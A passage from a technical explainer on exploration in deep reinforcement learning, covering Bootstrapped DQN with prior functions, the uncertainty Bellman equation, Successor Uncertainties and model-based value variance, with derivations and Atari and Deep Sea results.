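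Following one head for a whole episode is just as important. In 2016, Osband and colleagues ran experiments on chains of states with a small reward at the near end and a much larger one at the far end. They compared Bootstrapped DQN with two agents that had the same network design, one that picked a new head at every step and one that chose each action by a majority vote of the heads. Only Bootstrapped DQN succeeded on long chains. An agent that changes heads at every step keeps abandoning plans before they lead to a reward, and a majority vote overrides a lone head that assigns the far end a high value.

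### When every head predicts zero

Resampling can only reproduce what is in the data. If the agent has never received a reward, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and all the heads can learn to predict zero everywhere. Their predictions then match even in states that are missing from the data, so the agent has no reason to visit those states.

Osband and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2018 by fitting small networks to eleven points on a line. The first ten had the value 0 and the last had 5. Networks that differed only in their starting weights made almost the same predictions everywhere, which implied almost no uncertainty. Networks trained on resampled data made different predictions beyond the last point, because some of the samples left out the 5. Before the first point, where the nearby data were all zeros, their predictions were almost identical, even far from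 the data.

The 2016 agent had relied on random starting weights to keep its heads different, and its designers had warned that this would not always be enough. The 2018 remedy was to add a fixed prior function *p_k* to each head's trainable network *f*. For head *k*, with data *D_k*, the training loss is

$$\sum_{t\in D_k}\Big(r_t + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(f_{\theta_k^-}+p_k\big)(s'_t,a') - \big(f_{\theta_k}+p_k\big)(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

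Where there are data, *f* learns to cancel the prior. If the correct value is 0 and the prior function gives 0.7, *f* learns −0.7. In a state far from the data, *f* is not trained to cancel the prior, so the heads' value estimates still differ and some predict a reward. Whenever the agent reaches the edge of the region it has explored, only one head needs to assign a high value to the next unknown step. That head's TD targets then propagate the high value back to the start. The prior functions therefore do not have to produce a good policy by themselves, which would be exponentially unlikely in Deep Sea.

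The scale of the prior function matters. In a task where the agent must swing a pole upright by moving a cart, an agent with a small prior stood still to avoid the penalty for moving, while a large prior took longer to unlearn. Osband and colleagues left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues have since worked on better-shaped ones.

### A case where the samples are exact

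In one setting, training with a random prior function gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. The function has to be linear in its unknown weights, and the prior and the noise have to be Gaussian. The smallest example has a single unknown number θ, with prior mean 0 and variance λ. The agent has *n* measurements *y_i*, each with noise of variance σ². It generates a sample as follows:

1. Draw θ̃ from the prior. This plays the part of the prior function.
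2. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to every measurement, giving *ỹ_i*.
3. Find the correction δ that minimises

$$\sum_i(\tilde y_i-\tilde\theta-\delta)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\delta^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tilde\theta+\delta=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{\sum_i\tilde y_i}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\tilde\theta}{\lambda}\right),\qquad \tau=\frac{n}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The average of this quantity over the random draws is Σ*y_i*/(σ²τ), which is the posterior mean. Its variance is

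$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\left(\frac{n\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2}\right)=\frac{1}{\tau}$$

which is the posterior variance. The same argument works with many weights.

The deep version differs from this by using nonlinear networks, resampling data instead of adding Gaussian noise, and omitting the penalty on the correction from its loss. In the linear case, the agent could equally well penalise the distance between its weights and a random draw from the prior, but with deep networks that alternative did much worse. Osband and colleagues suspect that a penalty on a very large number of weights only weakly constrains the few outputs that matter.

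### Why two cheaper estimates fail

Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. Some researchers leave it on after training and treat the variation in the output as a posterior distribution, a method that needs only one network. Osband and colleagues prove that this variation does not shrink when the same data are repeated. Training minimises the average loss over the data, and copying every data point a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of the outputs also stay the same.

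A linear network that estimates a single average shows the effect. If it has *d* units and keeps each with probability *q*, the standard deviation of its output is always the mean output times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{dq}}$$

With ten units and *q* = 0.5, this factor is about 0.32, so an estimate of 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.2, whether it is based on ten observations or ten million. If a Thompson sampling agent uses dropout to choose between two actions with slightly different average rewards, it never stops occasionally choosing the worse one, because there is always some chance that dropout switches off every unit behind the better action's estimate.

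Osband and colleagues call the lemma about repeated data somewhat contrived, and a later variant of dropout learns its rate from the data. That variant does not address the second lemma, which concerns independent targets. If an agent fits one random value to another by minimising the expected squared difference, and treats the two as independent, the best fit has zero variance, so the uncertainty disappears in a single backup even if every calculation is exact. Most methods that learn a probability distribution over the weights of a value network used this loss. An agent could instead try to match the target's whole distribution, an approach Osband and colleagues left to future work.

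### Results in Deep Sea and Atari

The 2018 experiments used Deep Sea grids from *N* = 5 to *N* = 60, with 20 heads, five runs per setting and up to 500,000 episodes. Only bootstrapped DQN with prior functions scaled to large grids, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly as *N*³. Random actions would need 2^60 episodes at *N* = 60. Bootstrapped DQN without prior functions did better than random exploration but failed on the larger grids. Dropout and Noisy Networks also failed to scale, even after tuning.

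Deep Sea has few enough states to store their values in a table, so the experiments also included the pole task, which requires the agent to generalise. The pole starts hanging down, moving the cart incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the agent gets a reward only while the pole is balanced upright near the centre. Only the agent with prior functions ever earned a positive total reward. It was compared with ordinary DQN, Bootstrapped DQN without priors, and a leading distributional method for continuous control.

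The Atari results, mostly from the 2016 agent without prior functions, are less clear. Osband and colleagues trained it with ten heads on 49 games for 200 million frames each. They report that it reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN. But its best scores were no better overall. According to their table, it beat an improved version of DQN on 24 games, lost on 24 and tied on Pong. For example, it scored 855 on Breakout against the improved DQN's 437, but 9,083 on Seaquest against 19,184. Successor Uncertainties, a later method, outscored it on most of the same games.

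The gain in learning speed also has more than one possible cause. On a measure of reward collected over the first 20 million frames of 14 games, DQN scored 0.35, the standard version of Bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41, and a second version scored 0.62. The second version differed only in summing the gradients from the ten heads in the shared layers instead of averaging them, which in effect raises the learning rate of those layers. Much of its improvement over DQN may therefore have come from the higher learning rate. This version sometimes stopped improving too early, so the main results use averaging.

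Bootstrapped DQN had trouble with the games that seem to need deep exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN received no reward in 200 million. But it failed to learn from reaching the key, and its best score was only 100. In 2018, Osband and colleagues found that adding prior functions made a large difference to exploration in this game, though their test used a stronger base learning algorithm and only three runs per setting.

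On Atari, performance was similar for every value of *p* in step 3 of the algorithm, so the main runs used *p* = 1, which gives every head all the data. The heads still learned distinct policies, and the 2016 paper offers several explanations. The heads start from different weights, and their separate targets can widen small initial differences. Atari games are also deterministic, so each transition is the correct one for its state and action, and resampling has no noise to capture.

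### The cost of a crowd

An ensemble of *K* full networks takes about *K* times the memory and computation of one. Sharing the lower layers greatly reduces this, but also makes the heads more alike. With ten heads, the 2016 agent ran less than 20% slower than DQN. A few heads brought most of the benefit on Breakout, and in Deep Sea the gains from larger ensembles levelled off early. An ensemble of 20 heads with 20 prior networks is still noticeably slower than a single network, and each further head uses more memory.

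In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that members of a diverse ensemble can perform much worse than a single agent trained in the ordinary way. With ten heads, each head controls about a tenth of the episodes and has to learn from the other heads' behaviour in the rest. A single agent that overestimates an action will normally try it and discover the error, but a head in an ensemble may have to wait its turn while the memory fills up with data about actions it would not have taken. Osband and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that training on such data could make TD learning unstable.

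Lin and colleagues found that the obvious remedies, a larger memory or a smaller ensemble, either failed to restore performance consistently or gave up the advantages of having an ensemble. They had more success when they also trained each member to predict the other members' values, which improves its features. Letting the heads vote can also make up for weak individual heads. Osband and colleagues observed in 2016 that the vote often beat every individual head, and they used it to produce their Atari scores. Those scores therefore do not measure how well the heads played on their own, although individual heads did the exploring.

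### One network and invented data

An agent that follows one value function per episode needs only one sample at a time. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, October 2026) therefore replaces the ensemble with a single network. Its method, DP-DQN, is based on the idea that an agent is unsure of its values because it is unsure which distribution its data come from, so training on a randomly sampled data distribution gives a randomly sampled value function.

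The draws come from a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Each draw puts random weights on the real transitions and gives the remaining weight to invented ones. The invented transitions do the work of prior functions by giving the network something other than zeros to learn from where it has no data. Before each episode, the agent goes through three steps:

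1. It invents 50 transitions. In Deep Sea, each consists of a random cell, a random action, a random next cell and a reward drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They receive random weights *q_j* that add up to 1.
2. It trains the network for half as many steps as the episode will last. Each training step uses a new batch of real transitions together with the same invented ones.
3. It freezes the network and takes the highest-valued action throughout the episode.

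The loss in step 2 is

$$\sum_i w_i\big(y_i-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 + W\sum_j q_j\big(\tilde y_j-Q(\tilde s_j,\tilde a_j)\big)^2$$

*y* and *ỹ* are the TD targets of the real and invented transitions. *W* is the share of the weight given to invented transitions, and the real weights *w_i* sum to 1 − *W*. The agent draws *W* at random, with a mean of 4/(4 + *M*) with the Deep Sea settings, where *M* measures the amount of evidence.

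If *M* were the number of stored transitions, the invented data would have an average share of only 0.4% after fifty failed episodes of 20 steps, and the agent would stop exploring. DP-DQN therefore increases *M* according to how large the TD errors are compared with their usual size, so transitions that the network already predicts well add little to *M*. This keeps the agent exploring, but it is no longer the exact Bayesian rule. Since *M* is a single number for the whole environment, large TD errors in one part of the environment also weaken the invented data everywhere else. That suits Deep Sea, where the agent can stop exploring once it has found the only reward, but it might be a disadvantage where there are several rewards.

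On a 20-by-20 grid, DP-DQN solved Deep Sea in all ten runs, after 602 episodes on average. Bootstrapped DQN with 20 heads and 20 prior networks took 5,210 episodes. Each step took 0.43 milliseconds for DP-DQN, 1.05 for the ensemble and 0.38 for plain DQN, so DP-DQN's total computing time was about a twentieth of the ensemble's. DP-DQN without invented data failed in every run.

Vashishtha then tested 30 grid sizes up to *N* = 50, with six runs each and a larger network. The largest grid took 1,925 episodes on average, and learning time grew as about *N*^1.45. At that rate, doubling *N* multiplies the number of episodes by 2.7, compared with 8 for the ensemble's *N*³ growth. The two growth rates come from experiments with different networks and definitions of success, so the direct comparison at *N* = 20 is better evidence.

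Much of the advantage may come from optimism. The invented rewards average 0.5, while a real move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/*N*, so the agent initially expects high rewards in unknown cells. When Vashishtha drew the invented rewards from a normal distribution centred on zero, DP-DQN failed in every run at *N* = 20. It succeeded again when each invented reward was the highest of ten such draws, which raises the average to about 1.5. By contrast, the 2017 algorithm with a table of values explored Deep Sea well with a prior centred on zero. Vashishtha defends this optimism by arguing that the agent needs to know only the highest possible reward, a common assumption in theoretical work, and gets no hint about where the reward is.

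In some of the other tests, the prior contained more information. In a ten-state chain with a small, tempting reward at the start, the invented transitions moved in the correct direction for each action and assigned an average reward of 1 to the action that leads to the goal. DP-DQN found the goal in its first episode, but with such an informative prior, this is weak evidence of how well it explores without prior knowledge. In RiverSwim, a six-state task in which the agent swims against a current, DP-DQN with a neutral prior took 27 episodes, compared with 7 for posterior sampling over environments. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, DP-DQN took about 17 episodes, compared with 15 for Bootstrapped DQN.

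All these tasks have states that are easy to invent, such as a cell in a grid or a position and a speed. None involves playing from images, where random pixels would look nothing like a screen from the game. To explore Montezuma's Revenge this way, the agent would first need a model that can generate plausible screens.

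## The uncertainty Bellman equation: passing variance back through time

Bootstrapped DQN and DP-DQN both train whole value functions as samples, but an optimistic agent needs only an estimated value and a standard deviation for each action. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) showed how to bound the standard deviation with the same method that agents already use to learn values. The ordinary Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the values one step later, and the uncertainty Bellman equation does the same for variance, so a single network can learn both.

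### Deriving the equation

Suppose an agent has beliefs about the average rewards and the transition probabilities of its environment. Each draw from these beliefs gives an average reward r̂(*s*, *a*) and a set of probabilities P̂(*s′* | *s*, *a*). For a fixed policy π, these determine a sampled value:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

The value uncertainty is the variance of Q̂ over the draws. O'Donoghue and colleagues find an upper bound on this variance instead of evaluating the policy in many sampled environments. They make two assumptions. The first is that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. Any environment with episodes of at most *H* steps can meet this condition if the same state at different steps, such as 3 and 7, counts as two states. The second is that average rewards lie within a known range, so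 no value exceeds Q_max in magnitude, where Q_max is *H* times the largest reward.

The derivation has four steps. P̄ stands for the average of P̂ over the agent's beliefs, and Q̂′ for Q̂(*s′*, *a′*).

1. Separate the present from the future. Since the agent cannot return to *s*, the draw for r̂(*s*, *a*) is independent of everything that determines the later values. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of Q̂ is the variance of r̂ plus the variance of the sum.
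2. Bound the variance of the sum. The numbers π(*a′* | *s′*)P̄(*s′* | *s*, *a*) add up to 1, so they can serve as the weights of an average. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'}\pi\hat P\hat Q'\Big)\le\sum_{s',a'}\pi\bar P\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P\hat Q')}{\bar P^2}$$

3. Separate doubt about where the action leads from doubt about what happens there. P̂ and Q̂′ are independent, again because the agent cannot return to *s*, so

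$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P\hat Q')=\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q'^2]+\bar P^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q')$$

4. Replace the average of Q̂′² by its largest possible value, Q_max², and collect the terms.

The result is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(s,a)\le\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi\bar P\,\mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

$$\nu(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\,\hat r(s,a)+Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

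The quantity ν is the local uncertainty. It depends only on what the agent knows about the present state and action, so it is a form of one-step uncertainty. The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality with an equality:

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi\bar P\,u(s',a')$$

Both *u* and the true variance are zero after the last step of an episode. Each step backwards from there adds at least as much to *u* as to the true variance, so *u* is never less than the true variance.

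A discount factor γ multiplies later values by γ and therefore their variances by γ². In the three-state chain, the untried action *b* has a variance of 1. If the policy always takes *b* and γ is 0.7, *u* is 0.49 for action *a* in s2 and 0.24 for *a* in s1. Their square roots, 0.7 and 0.49, are the exact standard deviations. If the policy takes *b* only half the time, the equation averages the variances of the two actions in s3 and gives a standard deviation of 0.35 at s1. The true figure is 0.245, and the difference comes from the inequality in step 2.

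*Mind Dreamer* (2026), a method that trains an agent partly on imagined states, uses the squared discount factor to keep the agent from pursuing distant states where its model is unreliable. At γ = 0.99, a variance 100 steps away counts for 13% of its value, compared with 37% for a reward. This helps only if the bonus is the variance, because the standard deviation, its square root, shrinks at the same rate as a reward.

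The transition term can make the bound very loose. Suppose episodes last 20 steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that Q_max is 20. If an action has two possible next states and the agent has tried it 100 times, the usual prior bounds the transition term at 20² × 2/100, or 8. Over 20 such steps the variance bound adds up to 160, which is a standard deviation of 12.6 for a value that must lie between −20 and 20. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, call the guaranteed constant too loose in most cases and note that practical versions use a smaller one chosen by hand. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) replaces the bound with an exact equation.

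### Variances add, standard deviations do not

A novelty bonus such as 1/√n is usually proportional to a standard deviation, and the agent adds up these bonuses along a path. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a choice between two actions to show the problem with this. Suppose the agent has tried each action ten times. The first action leads to a single random reward with a variance of 1. The second leads to a chain of ten states, each with an independent random reward whose variance is 0.1, so the total reward has the same variance in both cases.

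| | Single reward | Chain of ten rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance of each estimated average | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum of those variances | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True standard deviation of the value | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the standard deviations | 0.32 | 1.0 |

The agent is equally unsure of the two values, but summing the bonuses makes the chain look about three times as uncertain. In general, the sum is too large by a factor of √H. The agent would have to take the chain 100 times to bring the summed bonus down to 0.32, the level the single reward's bonus reached after ten tries.

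O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this problem 500 times with an average return of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. An agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation quickly settled on the first action, while an agent using summed bonuses took much longer and lost more reward. However, the uncertainty Bellman agent used Thompson sampling and the summed-bonus agent used optimism with a slowly growing coefficient, so how they added up uncertainty may not explain the whole gap.

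The argument assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten rewards in the chain had the same unknown average, overestimating one would mean overestimating them all, and the true standard deviation would be 1.0. Summing the bonuses would then give the correct figure, and the uncertainty Bellman equation would give one that is too low, even though *u* is supposed to be an upper bound. Neural networks generalise from one state to another, so errors in their estimates are often related. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that independence cannot generally be assumed for deep networks, and they offer the sum of standard deviations as a safe upper limit.

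Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, compared the two ways of adding while training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The next state is the text with that token added, so the agent knows it exactly and the transition term vanishes. That leaves only the uncertainty about rewards, which they estimated from how rarely the model had produced similar text. Across six benchmarks, the model solved 67.4% of problems at least once in a fixed number of attempts when they added variances and then took the square root, 66.2% when they added standard deviations, and 65.8% with no bonus. The average success rates per attempt were 42.2%, 41.9% and 40.5%, so most of the gain per attempt came from having a bonus at all. The comparison is not a clean test of the equation, because their formula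 divides the summed variances by the length of the answer, which stops the bonus from growing with the number of steps.

### A second output for uncertainty

Without exact visit counts, an agent needs another estimate of the local uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues take it from the last layer of DQN's network. That layer is linear. The earlier layers turn a screen into a list of features φ(*s*), and the estimated value of action *a* is a weighted sum of these features. If the features were fixed, this would be ordinary linear regression, which has a standard formula for the variance of a prediction:

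$$\frac{1}{\hat n(s,a)}=\phi(s)^{\top}\Big(\sum_i\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\phi(s)$$

The sum runs over the states in which the agent took action *a*. If each state had its own feature, the right-hand side would equal one over the number of times the agent took *a* in that state, so the formula extends counting to states that share features. The right-hand side is small when the agent has often taken *a* in states with similar features, and large when the features are unusual.

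Since the features come from a network trained to predict values, they should reflect what matters in the game. In Breakout, for example, they have to represent the ball but not changes in the background. The resulting measure of novelty is then more relevant to the task than the RND error.

The agent adds a second head to the network to predict *u*, and repeats the following steps:

1. For each available action *b*, read the estimated value Q(*s*, *b*) and the uncertainty *u*(*s*, *b*) from the two heads.
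2. Draw a separate random number ζ_b for each action from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Take the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,b)+\beta\,\zeta_b\sqrt{u(s,b)}$$

4. Train the value head as in DQN. Train the uncertainty head towards its own TD target:

$$\frac{1}{\hat n(s,a)}+\gamma^2u(s',a')$$

Training the uncertainty head does not change the layers it shares with the value head, so its constantly changing target cannot disturb the value estimates. The additions slow DQN by only about 10%. The constant β sets the amount of noise, and O'Donoghue and colleagues chose 0.01 after trying several values. The size of *u* is therefore not meaningful by itself, and the agent uses *u* only to compare how uncertain different actions are.

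The upper bound no longer holds for this agent. In Atari games, the agent can revisit a state within an episode, and its policy changes throughout training. The local uncertainty formula leaves out uncertainty about the features, and training solves the equation only approximately. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge most of these departures and describe the deep version as a heuristic.

### Atari results from 2018

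They tested two versions on 57 games, with three runs of 200 million frames per game. The one-step version uses the target in step 4. The *n*-step version adds up the local uncertainties over 150 steps before using the prediction for a later state, so uncertainty about distant states reaches earlier states sooner. They compared both with ordinary DQN and a DQN agent that received the square root of the local uncertainty as a novelty bonus. The scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and an expert human at 100.

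| Method | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 689 | 21 |
| DQN with novelty bonus | 77 | 473 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step | 95 | 776 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, *n*-step | 126 | 440 | 35 |

The median is the better guide here because one game, Atlantis, accounts for about 500 points of DQN's mean. The *n*-step version scored best on 32 games and the one-step version on 14.

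The two versions learn values in the same way and use the same local uncertainty, so the 31-point difference between their median scores is good evidence that the speed at which uncertainty reaches earlier states affects how well an agent plays. On Freeway, the one-step version scored 0 and the *n*-step version scored 126. On Enduro, they scored 10 and 154. DQN scored 81 and 92 on these games, so the one-step noise seriously hurt performance on both.

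In Montezuma's Revenge, the one-step version consistently earned about 500 points after 200 million frames, enough to collect the first key and move into the second room. The *n*-step version had made almost no progress by then. In a longer run with slightly more noise, it reached about 3,000 points after 500 million frames, which O'Donoghue and colleagues described as close to the best results of the time. RND scored much higher later that year, with about four times as many frames.

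### Up twenty times in a row

Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, found a flaw in how the agent uses these variances. Their test is a tree with *L* levels. At each level the agent can move up, which takes it to the next level, or down, which ends the episode. The agent receives a reward only if it moves up *L* times in a row. As in Deep Sea, the action that moves the agent up varies from state to state.

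Until the agent finds the reward, its average estimates are all zero. Suppose the standard deviation of its estimate is 10 for moving up and 0.1 for moving down. It draws one value for each action and takes the action with the higher value. The draw for "up" will usually be far from zero, but it is as likely to be −8 as 8, so the agent moves up with a probability of one half. The draws at different levels are independent, so the probability of reaching the top of *L* levels is (1/2)^*L*. For 20 levels, this is about one in a million per episode, whatever the variances.

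The proof covers any method that draws values independently for each state and action, provided that the distributions are symmetric and have the same centre for all the actions in a state. By symmetry, no action can have more than an even chance of being the best, and because the draws are independent, these chances multiply from state to state. Drawing the noise once per episode, as Bootstrapped DQN does with its heads, would not help, because the agent meets each state of the tree only once in an episode, and a high value for moving up at one level would still be unrelated to the values at the next.

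Janz and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. On the tree, the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than choosing actions at random, and changing its settings made no difference. Bootstrapped DQN learned to climb large trees. Their own method, Successor Uncertainties, did too, with about a twenty-fifth of the computation.

Earlier benchmarks often hid the problem because the same action was correct in every state, so a network could ignore the state and prefer one action. Janz and colleagues prove that a Bayesian network with a single hidden unit would then solve a tree of any height in a median of one episode, without learning anything.

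The equal averages matter to the argument because once an agent has learned that one action is better, its noise has less influence. This may be why the method could still do well on many Atari games. An agent could also break the symmetry by starting with estimates higher than any possible return. Each action it tried would then return less than estimated, so untried actions would look better. Janz and colleagues reply that this effect fades quickly in neural networks, because training on familiar states also lowers the estimates for states the agent has never seen.

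### Neither sufficient nor necessary

The tree example shows that correct variances are not enough for posterior sampling. Janz and colleagues say that a model propagates uncertainty if the mean and variance of every value match those implied by the agent's beliefs about the environment. A model can meet this condition and still explore no better than chance, because the condition does not constrain how the values at different states vary together.

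They also prove that correct variances are not necessary. A posterior sampling agent uses a sampled value function only to find the best action in each state. Suppose the agent has a perfect set of sampled value functions and doubles every value. The best action in each state stays the same, so the agent behaves as before, but all the variances are four times too large.

The published proof is longer. It constructs new random values separately for each state so that each action is best with the right probability. This reproduces each state's action probabilities but loses the connections between states, which the tree shows are essential. The doubling argument preserves those connections and is enough to prove the claim.

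### Why the equation still suits optimism

An optimistic agent takes the action with the highest score rather than choosing at random. In the tree, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and a coefficient of 1, the scores are 10 for moving up and 0.1 for moving down. The agent therefore moves up at every level where it has identified the right action and the unknown lies above. Because optimism uses only means and variances, Janz and colleagues themselves call propagation of uncertainty desirable for optimistic methods.

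Oren and colleagues defend the equation with the same point and provide evidence from Deep Sea. Their agents are based on AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through possible futures. In a 40-by-40 grid, plain AlphaZero never found the goal in 20 runs. A version that learned *u* with a separate head and chose actions optimistically found it in 91% of 35 runs. The successful runs took about 22,800 steps (570 episodes) on average, whereas random actions would need about a trillion episodes. Combining the uncertainties of many possible futures during the search, instead of relying on the head's prediction for the next state, reduced the average to about 10,500 steps.

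The AlphaZero agents had a correct model of how actions move them through the grid. A similar agent based on MuZero, which learns its own model, found the goal in only 57% of runs when it used the uncertainty head alone, even though it had exact visit counts for the local uncertainty. When it also used the uncertainty in its search, it found the goal in every run.

The uncertainty head has a weakness of its own. Like any network, it can give a low number for a state it has never seen, which is exactly where the agent needs a high one. Oren and colleagues therefore use the head's output only when it is larger than

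$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is the value *u* would have if every later step were as unfamiliar as the present one. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50 times the local uncertainty, so an unfamiliar state gets a high uncertainty estimate regardless of what the head predicts. The agent therefore relies on novelty to recognize unfamiliar states and on the learned *u* to reach them.

Imagawa and colleagues applied optimism to proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Their agent maximises its expected return plus a multiple of √u for the policy as a whole. They used the RND error as the local uncertainty, so their method differed from ordinary RND mainly in how it combined the errors along a path. In a small grid with two rewarding tiles, worth 0.5 and 0.3 on average, the optimistic agent learned more efficiently than RND. Among the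 six Atari games they tested, they single out only Frostbite, where the agent learned faster, but the gain was less pronounced than in the grid.

### One random vector for every state

Successor Uncertainties keeps posterior sampling and restores the connections between states. It assumes that the expected reward for an action is a weighted sum of features φ(*s*, *a*), with one unknown weight vector *w* for the whole environment. The value of an action is then a weighted sum of the features the agent expects to encounter from that point on:

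$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^{\top}w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_0+\gamma\phi_1+\gamma^2\phi_2+\dots\big]$$

The agent can learn the successor features ψ by TD learning, with features in place of rewards, because ψ equals the current features plus γ times the expected ψ at the next step. It learns *w* by Bayesian linear regression of the observed rewards on the features, which gives a Gaussian belief about *w* with mean μ and covariance Σ. At the start of each episode, it draws a single *w* from this belief and takes the action with the highest ψᵀ*w* in every state.

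Two sampled values are now related whenever the futures they lead to have features in common:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat Q(s,a),\hat Q(s',a')\big)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\psi(s',a')$$

Suppose an agent on the 20-level tree knows how to climb and knows that every reward is zero except the one at the top, which might be positive or negative. Its draw of *w* contains one number for that reward. In half of the episodes that number is positive, so moving up looks better than moving down at all 20 levels and the agent climbs to the top. Independent draws at each level, with the same variances, would take it there in about one episode in a million.

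A real agent has to discover the levels as it goes. Janz and colleagues prove that an agent that has moved up so far is more likely than not to do so again. The confidence in this guarantee quickly approaches certainty as the agent revisits a state. The proof assumes a separate feature for each state and action, random exploration up to that point, and fully trained successor features. It guarantees only a probability above one half at each level, and an agent with a 51% chance of moving up at each of 20 levels would reach the top only about once in 700,000 attempts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the method works. In Deep Sea, the method's learning time grew as *N*^2.5 on grids with up to 160 rows, compared with *N*³ for Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions.

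For Atari, a network learns φ, ψ and the average weights together. One term in the training loss makes the successor features consistent from step to step, a second fits the rewards, and a third fits the values. The third would be unnecessary if the other two reached zero, but it improved results. The agent gradually reduces the influence of old data when it calculates Σ, because the features change as the network learns.

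After 200 million frames on each of 49 games, Successor Uncertainties beat Bootstrapped DQN on 36 games, the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 and DQN on 42. Its median score was 209% of human level, compared with 160% for Bootstrapped DQN, 107% for the uncertainty Bellman equation and 100% for DQN. These comparisons use published scores for the older methods. The Bootstrapped DQN scores are for the 2016 agent without prior functions, and the uncertainty Bellman equation scores match the pattern of its one-step version, not the stronger *n*-step one. The agents also had different training settings, so the results do not isolate the effect of correlated values.

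Results on games with rare rewards were mixed. Successor Uncertainties scored 1,422 on Venture, compared with 213 for Bootstrapped DQN and −15 for the uncertainty Bellman equation. On Montezuma's Revenge, Successor Uncertainties scored 0, while the uncertainty Bellman equation reached 499 despite its independent noise. Janz and colleagues used one-step updates throughout and thought that longer ones were the most promising improvement, which fits the large gain from the *n*-step version of the uncertainty Bellman equation. In 2024, Murphy still presented Successor Uncertainties as a way to do posterior sampling with neural networks.

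The main weakness of Successor Uncertainties is that it models uncertainty only about rewards. It learns a single estimate of ψ, which amounts to treating the transition frequencies observed so far as exact. Suppose a door leads to a treasure room a fifth of the time and to an empty room otherwise. An agent that opens it twice has a 64% chance of finding the empty room both times. If it does, it will expect the empty room every time, and once it knows that room well it will have little reason to try the door again. The uncertainty Bellman equation includes uncertainty about where an action leads, but multiplies it by the largest value the agent could obtain. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that Successor Uncertainties may underestimate value uncertainty because it ignores uncertainty about transitions, and suggest that a transition model that works in large environments could improve it.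 The method also learns successor features for only one policy, the average of those its samples produce, although each sampled value function implies its own policy.

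## Exact value variance from learned models

An agent can account for unknown transitions more precisely if it learns a model of its environment, which predicts the next state and reward. It keeps several models that all fit its data. For a fixed policy, each model implies its own Q-function, and the spread of these Q-functions is the value uncertainty.

In an example adapted from *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, an agent receives a reward of 100 if it passes two gates in a row, and nothing if it fails at either. It believes its chance of passing the first gate is 0.6 or 0.7, and its chance of passing the second is 0.4 or 0.5. The four combinations are the possible models, and all are equally likely. There is no discounting.

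| Chance at first gate | Chance at second gate | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 |

The four values have a mean of 29.25 and a variance of 15.7, so the standard deviation is about 4. In a larger environment the agent cannot list every model, but it can compute the same variance by working backwards one step at a time.

### Total variance minus chance

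Let V be the value function in one model and V̄ its average over all the models. Let *p* be one model's transition probabilities and p̄ their average, which defines the mean model. If the rewards are known, the variance *U* of the value satisfies

$$U(s)=\gamma^2\Big(u(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[U(s')\big]\Big)$$

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big]$$

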